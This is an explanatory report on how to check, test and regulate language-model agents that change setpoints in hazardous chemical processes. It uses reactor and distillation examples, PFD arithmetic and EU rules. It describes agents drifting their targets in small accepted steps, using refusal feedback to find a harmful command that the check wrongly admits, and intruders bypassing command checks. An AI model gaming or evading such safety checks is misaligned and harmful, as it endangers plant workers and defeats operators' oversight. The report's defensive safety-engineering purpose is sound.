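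Their framework requires the agent to submit a record that includes the action, the suspected fault, the evidence with its sources, and a way to undo the change. Fixed rules then test whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the agent has understood the hazard well enough, the action is within the agent's authority and procedures, and the physical consequences are acceptable. The rules reject a record that fails any test, even if the rest of it is good.

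Several of their rules would improve the reactor's check. Evidence should be judged by its source, so a coolant reading taken directly from the instrument counts, but the agent's statement that the jacket is clean does not. The plant sets how far ahead the simulation runs, so the agent can't choose a period too short to show the harm. Poor evidence can reduce the agent's authority, but the agent can't gain authority by saying the situation is urgent. If the two level sensors disagree, for example, the agent should lose permission to change setpoints and be able only to advise.

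ADMITBench also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as answers, because an agent that must always propose a change will do so even when it knows too little. Misra and colleagues have so far published two process descriptions, for a reactor and a distillation column, but no results from language models. They state that their framework doesn't replace a LOPA or SIL verification.

*From Detection to Action* reports results from a working check. Agents proposed responses to faults in two simulated processes, a set of mixing tanks and a stirred reactor. A program tested each proposal in simulation against interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery. It sent failed proposals back with the reason, and a separate safety system took over if no acceptable proposal arrived in time.

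GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs with the tanks and 28 of 30 with the reactor. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of the tank runs and 23 of the reactor runs. A run counted as a failure if the agent found no approved action, even though the fallback might have kept the plant running. The success rates therefore measure how useful the agents were, not how often the check would let a harmful command through.

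The two models differed most when the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost shut. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four of ten, and corrections never fixed a run that had started badly. With a worn pump in the mixing process, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device it needed, but it often switched on the worn main pump too. A check should therefore look for commands that don't belong in a plan as well as missing ones.

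Telling an agent why a command was refused helps it correct the command, but also helps it find a harmful command that the check wrongly accepts. If the check misses one harmful command in 100 and the agent tries five unrelated harmful commands, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The plant should limit the number of attempts and alert an operator when the agent reaches the limit.

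Speed is also a limitation. The runs averaged between 33 and 52 seconds, which is fast enough for the reactor's level but too slow for closing a generator's breaker at the right instant.

### How the check can fail

The check depends on the readings it receives. When the level can rise 0.9 points a minute, a ten-minute-old reading may be nine points too low, so every reading needs a time stamp and a maximum age. A false reading is worse because it looks current. If the display shows 60% when the true level is 72%, an approved setpoint of 66% fills the vessel to 78%, two points below the trip. The simulation starts from the same false level and predicts no problem. Comparing two sensors or calculating a mass balance can reveal the false reading, unless an intruder can alter all the inputs.

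Even with perfect readings, the check's model of the plant may be wrong. The check that blocked the level change used a model that included the drop in the jacket's capacity to 105 kilowatts, caused by deposits. If the model had still assumed 130, the check would have let the mixture heat up. Rosenthal's experiment couldn't reveal such errors, because the check used an exact copy of the program that stood in for the real column. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that its simulation can test responses only to faults that somebody has modelled in advance.

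Engineers can reduce this risk by also simulating each command with pessimistic values, such as a jacket that performs 20% worse than the latest estimate. The check should also compare its past predictions with what happened. If it predicted a steady temperature but the mixture warmed by two degrees, the agent should lose its authority until somebody has explained the difference.

Harm can also come after the simulation ends. If the reactor is too cold, reactant builds up without reacting, and a 30-minute simulation may show no problem. A longer simulation helps, but small errors in the model grow with time. It is safer to limit how much the mixture would heat up if all the unreacted material reacted at once, because that limit works however late the reaction comes. Suppose 100 kilograms of unreacted material have collected in a vessel that holds 1,200 kilograms. Reacting all at once, they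 would release 40,000 kilojoules and heat the mixture by 40,000/(1,200 × 3) = 11°C.

Commands that are safe individually can cause harm together, as they did in the distillation study. When the feed changed and purity drifted, the agent sometimes treated the drifting value as its new target. Each new target was only slightly worse than the last, and the agent broke none of the nine constraints in 30 simulated minutes. The check accepted these early steps in every run and intervened only when the column was well away from its original target.

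At the operating point where this happened most, the check still reduced the agent's near-worst error, measured as total deviation over time, from 11.5 to 0.77. Predictive control alone typically had an error of about 0.38. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions cut the drift from six runs in ten to none. That change is easy to make, but Rosenthal tested it on only one model, and a plant can't rely on an instruction as much as on a limit.

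The reactor's check should measure changes from the approved setpoint as well as from the latest one. If the only limit were 2 points per command, an agent sending a command every five minutes could raise the level setpoint from 60% to 80% in ten commands. The fixed range of 50% to 70% prevents this. Harmful sequences involving several setpoints, such as feeding a cold mixture and warming it later, are harder to stop, which is another reason to limit the unreacted material. The check should also handle commands one at a time, because an operator's change and an agent's change may each be safe alone but dangerous together.

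The last failure is an unsafe fallback. In the distillation study, the fallback was the last accepted target, which had drifted along with the agent. The check kept the column from getting much worse, but the column did not return to its specification within the hour in any run that Rosenthal examined. In an earlier test, the check blocked some of the agent's attempts to return to specification because the simulation predicted impossible flows.

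A stored set of approved setpoints avoids the drift, but may be wrong for the reactor's present state. If the vessel has cooled and contains unreacted material, returning to the normal temperature could start the runaway reaction that the fallback is supposed to prevent. The safe response is to stop the feed, keep cooling, and warm the mixture only on a chemist's instruction or according to a written procedure. Engineers therefore need to prepare a fallback for each kind of problem before the agent sends its first command.

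### Whether the check counts as a protection layer

A command check can meet some of Rausand's requirements for a protection layer, since engineers can make it specific to one hazard and test it as often as they like. It is much harder to make the check independent of the control system, because it reads that system's sensors, uses its network and writes to its PLC. An intruder who has taken over the PLC can bypass the check, so it can't be counted as protection against an attack on the control system.

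When the agent itself makes a mistake, the check is at least separate from the source of the error. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the check would miss a harmful command. That rate depends on the check's plant model and on the commands the agent proposes, and both can change from week to week. A simulated test in which the check and the plant use the same equations can't measure it.

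IEC 61511 limits the credit for a protection layer in an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of 10. Even if a plant could justify that much for a command check, overfills would fall by only about half in the example of the agent that pushes the level to the trip 12 times a year. The check would stop nine in ten of those commands, leaving 1.2 demands a year. By the formula for frequent demands, overfills would fall from 0.0092 to 0.0042 a year, still far more than the 0.0005 without the agent.

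In a LOPA, engineers should therefore treat the command check as part of the control system and give it no credit. Its benefit will appear in the number of demands that operators record, and fewer trips are worth paying for. If engineers need a layer they can credit, they should implement the one rule that prevents the accident, such as closing the feed when the level is high, as a safety function with its own sensor, logic solver and valve.

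## Testing and accepting the protection

The safeguards protect the reactor only if the plant has built and wired them as the drawings show. IEC 61511 therefore requires owners to validate a safety system and arrange an independent assessment before the hazard is present. The same should apply to protection the standard covers in less detail, such as the command check and the return to manual control.

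### Acceptance tests for the reactor

Technicians can do most of the tests with water in the vessel. Water raises the level, flows through the orifice and gives up heat to the jacket, and it does little harm if a valve sticks.

Safeguards that back each other up need separate tests. Either of the two shutoff valves can stop the feed on its own, so a test that only checks the level would pass even if one valve were rusted open. Technicians should hold one valve open with a temporary air supply while they trip the other, then repeat the test with the valves' roles reversed and remove the air supply.

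The mechanical stop on the coolant valve needs a heat test. Technicians fill the vessel with water at the reaction temperature, drive the valve against its stop, and measure the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise. If 2 kilograms of cooling water flow through the jacket every second, it must leave at least 120/(2 × 4.2) = 14.3°C warmer than it entered.

The limits in the table are for illustration.

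| What the plant must show | Test | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The high-level function stops the feed | Fill the vessel past 80%, testing each shutoff valve alone | It trips above 81%, a valve takes more than 10 seconds, or liquid still leaks through |
| The high-temperature function stops the feed but not the coolant | Heat the function's sensor in a bath | Feed continues, or coolant flow falls |
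| The safety system works without the control system | Switch off the PLC, its network and its login server in turn, and repeat both trips | Either trip fails or slows down |
| The link to the displays is one-way | Send test messages from the display side and record what reaches the logic solver | One message arrives |
| Transmitters reject remote changes | Lock each hardware switch and try to change the range | Any setting changes |
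| The float switch works alone | Lift the float while the logic solver keeps its own contact closed | Either shutoff valve stays open |
| The coolant can handle the largest feed | Run the heat test, then run the feed pump at full speed | The jacket removes less than 120 kilowatts, or the feed exceeds 0.30 kilograms a second |
| The analogue temperature switch works alone | Heat only its own sensor | Feed continues, or the raised tank doesn't drain into the jacket |
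| A false trip is harmless | Trip every safety function at once | The stirrer or coolant pump stops |
| The command check tells good commands from bad ones | Send each command in two reactor states that need opposite answers, then cut the check's power | One harmful command passes, an approved setpoint is blocked, or anything gets through without power |
| Conventional control takes over | Disconnect the agent halfway through a change | Its last setpoints stay in force after two missed updates |
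| Operators can run the vessel by hand | Have a normal night shift hold the level for four hours with the displays off | The level leaves 50–70%, or the shift needs extra people |

Engineers have to correct for the differences between water and the liquid it replaces. At the same pressure drop, an orifice that passes 0.30 kilograms of water a second passes only about 0.27 of a liquid 20% less dense, and more than 0.30 of a denser one. A float also sits lower in a lighter liquid, so the switch acts later. Testing with water can't show whether the extra coolant would stop a real runaway. The plant needs the chemist's laboratory results for that, and should not start without them.

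The separation tests are the least conclusive because they cover only the routes somebody thought of. A maintenance laptop that connects to both systems once a year will probably be absent during the tests. Inspectors should also walk through the plant and compare every cable with the drawings.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the command check wrongly admits a fraction p of the harmful commands it receives. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, engineers need enough tests that a check with p = 0.01 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

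0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

That means 299 tests without a failure. For a p of 0.001, the number is 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation.

If engineers allow one failure, they need 473 tests instead of 299 to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.01. They have to decide to allow it before testing starts. If they correct the program, they have to start the count again.

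By this calculation, one successful trip before start-up shows only that a safety function's failure probability is below 95%. Testing a shutoff valve 300 times would wear it out, so its PFD has to come from failure data on similar valves. The test before start-up is still essential because it finds errors such as swapped wires or a wrong limit, which would make the function fail every time.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose engineers simulate 30 different faults ten times each and see no failures. If the repeats of each fault always turn out the same way, the engineers have only 30 independent results, enough to support a failure probability below about 0.095. Treating all 300 runs as independent would wrongly lower that limit to about 0.01. The tests must also resemble the demands the plant will really face, and nobody knows the right mixture of rare emergencies to include.

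This kind of evidence is almost irrelevant against an attacker. Suppose the check gives the wrong answer in one reactor state out of 10,000. A series of 3,000 random tests has only a 26% chance of finding that state. If the tests miss it, the check still fails in fewer than one in 1,000 random demands, as claimed. But an attacker who finds the state can create it and send the harmful command, and the check will then fail every time.

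Engineers can test every case when the number of cases is small. If six yes-or-no conditions control the interlocks, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a program can try ten types of command in each with 640 tests. These tests cover the interlock logic completely, but not false readings or errors in the simulation.

For everything else, the plant can pay skilled testers to look for a harmful command that gets past the protection. A language model could help them, since the best one in PLCBench reached a bad state in most of its runs. Engineers can then fix any weakness the testers find. Finding none is mildly reassuring, but engineers can't calculate a failure probability from the number of attempts, because the next attacker may know something the testers didn't.

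### Introducing an agent in stages

An agent should get authority over the reactor only after four stages in which its mistakes cannot affect the process. The plant should write down the stopping rules before each stage, or managers who want the savings will be tempted to explain away bad results.

| Stage | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data: the agent reads past readings and reports faults | Known faults found, false reports, claims the data don't support | It misses a fault that led to a trip, or makes more than one false report a shift |
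| Simulation: it controls a simulated reactor through the command check | Harmful commands proposed, and harmful commands admitted | The check admits one, or more than one proposal in 100 is harmful |
| Real controllers, simulated process: its commands reach a real PLC on a test bench | Delays, response to lost connections, obedience to a stop order | It changes anything outside its permissions, or conventional control doesn't take over in time |
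| Beside operators: it reads the live plant and records what it would do | Proposals that the check or an engineer would reject | One proposal would have caused a trip |
| Narrow authority: it moves the level setpoint between 58% and 62% on day shifts | Demands on the safety functions, and times the level passes 75% | One unexplained demand, or four such rises in a month |

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes similar measures for agents in general, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether an agent waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. The paper presents them as evidence for a functional safety analysis, not as a substitute for one.

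Recorded data can't show how an agent controls a process, because the readings stay the same whatever it proposes. A simulation responds to the agent, but it needs equations developed separately from those in the command check. Otherwise, the simulation and the check will contain the same mistakes, as could have happened in the distillation study. The test bench can reveal problems that neither earlier stage includes, such as a controller that takes 20 seconds to confirm a new setpoint.

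Running the agent alongside operators tests it on real sensors, dirt and unusual maintenance work. However, the operators keep correcting the process, so this test can't show whether the agent would slowly drift away from its target without them. It is better to hide the agent's routine proposals from operators during this stage, because seeing them could influence the operators' decisions and make the comparison unfair. Operators should still see any warning of immediate danger.

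The last stage can't prove that the agent is safe. If T years pass without a demand, engineers can be 95% confident only that the demand rate is below about 3/T a year. Six months without a demand therefore supports a rate below about six a year, and it would take about 30 years without one to support the reactor's original rate of 0.1 a year.

Stopping after one demand is still a good rule, because if the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of any demand in six months would be 5%. Near misses give an earlier warning. If the level normally passes 75% once a month, it would pass it four or more times in a month by chance about once in 50 months.

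### When the model, prompt or tools change

A new model version, an extra tool or even a small edit to the prompt can change what the agent does, so each should go through the plant's ordinary change procedure. In the distillation study, adding one sentence to the prompt stopped the agent's drift, and an equally short addition might cause drift.

How much testing to repeat depends on the change. For a new model version, testing should restart with recorded data, because the old version's behavior isn't reliable evidence of how the new one will behave. For a new prompt, testing can start from simulation. A new tool also requires repeating the separation tests, because it may give the agent a route to equipment it couldn't reach before. The float switch and the high-level trip don't depend on the model, so they need no new tests unless the change adds a connection to them.

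The simulated part is fairly quick, since 3,000 runs at 40 seconds each take about 33 hours on one simulator. The part beside operators takes weeks, so a plant that updates its agent every month may never finish it and should update less often.

Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, and this limits how exactly a plant can repeat a test. Choosing a fixed version, where the provider offers one, should keep the model the same until the provider retires it, but the answers may still vary. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what other requests the computers are processing, can change one word and then everything after it. The provider may also change the filters around the model.

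Engineers can therefore repeat the inputs and compare how often the agent fails, but they can't expect identical commands. They need to replay each recorded fault more than once, because a new version that mishandles a fault one time in five has an 80% chance of passing one replay but only an 11% chance of passing all ten. The plant also needs to store everything the agent received and sent, because running the model again after an incident may not reproduce what it did.

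A model that runs on the plant's own computers, with fixed software and hardware, is much more repeatable than a hosted model. The plant can also decide when to change versions. If a provider retires a hosted model, the plant may have to run a full round of tests or return to conventional control.

### Guidance and law

No rule yet specifies how a plant can prove that a language-model agent is safe enough to control a hazardous process. The most specific guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and the EU AI Act set binding dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both and delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

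| Rule | What it asks for | From when |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing compulsory; it describes risks and methods | January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Requirements for AI in or beside safety functions | Still a draft in 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Testable safety functions, protection against tampering, records of software changes | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, safety components in critical infrastructure | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
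| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Requirements equivalent to the AI Act's | By 2 August 2028 |

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The reactor with its agent is an example of the second case. Nemko, a certification company, stresses that TR 5469 is informative and not mandatory.

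The report sorts AI into usage levels. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, AI has no effect on the safety function because the designers have separated the two well enough. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies these levels to a hydrogen system, whose designers put its AI at level D. The AI helps operators see where leaked gas may spread, while an independent shutdown system with a conventional logic solver provides the protection.

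An agent that only advises the reactor's operators could reasonably be classified as level D too. An agent that changes setpoints is harder to classify, because it can add demands on the safety system even if it can't access the logic solver. A plant that claims level D for such an agent should support the claim with the separation tests and a record of demands.

ISO/IEC plans a technical specification with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, to turn this guidance into requirements. Voting and comments on the committee draft of its third part, which covers examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, engineers should use the first part together with existing functional safety standards, so it will add to IEC 61508 and 61511, not replace them. Plants can prepare for the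 specification but shouldn't accept a supplier's claim of compliance with a draft.

The Machinery Regulation applies to machines with moving parts, such as the reactor's stirrer and pumps, while the vessel comes mainly under rules for pressure equipment. Manufacturers must ensure that users can test safety functions, and must supply any special equipment needed for the tests. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", which improves on considering only faults. Machines must also record changes to their software, and manufacturers must enable a five-year log of safety software versions.

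A safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" needs an assessment by an outside body. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase. A model that no longer learns after installation may fall outside it, even if it is as unpredictable as one that keeps learning.

Not every new model version will count as a "substantial modification" under the regulation. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. A plant should set a much lower threshold for repeating its tests.

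The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation for workplace safety, manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap until August 2028, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties. The second objection is mostly fair, but it overlooks the outside assessment and record-keeping that the Regulation requires for self-evolving systems. The gap comes mainly from the delay to the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products, which now also start on 2 August 2028. It would last longer for machinery only if the European Commission missed its deadline.

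For critical infrastructure, the AI Act covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. These sectors include a village water supply like Tureby's but not a chemical reactor that could kill ten people. AI that protected the reactor's vessel from overpressure might still become high-risk under the product rules in 2028.

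It is less clear which agents count as safety components. The European Union's amended definition excludes AI used only for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance. It still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an agent called an energy optimiser may still count. The text doesn't specify whether an agent counts if a relief valve would prevent the harm. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they aren't binding and have no formal adoption date.

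Agents already on the market before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Owners therefore have a reason to put off replacing a flawed model, since a new version could trigger the full set of duties. A water company that installs an agent in 2027 should budget for compliance from the start, so that it can afford to replace the model when tests show a replacement is needed.
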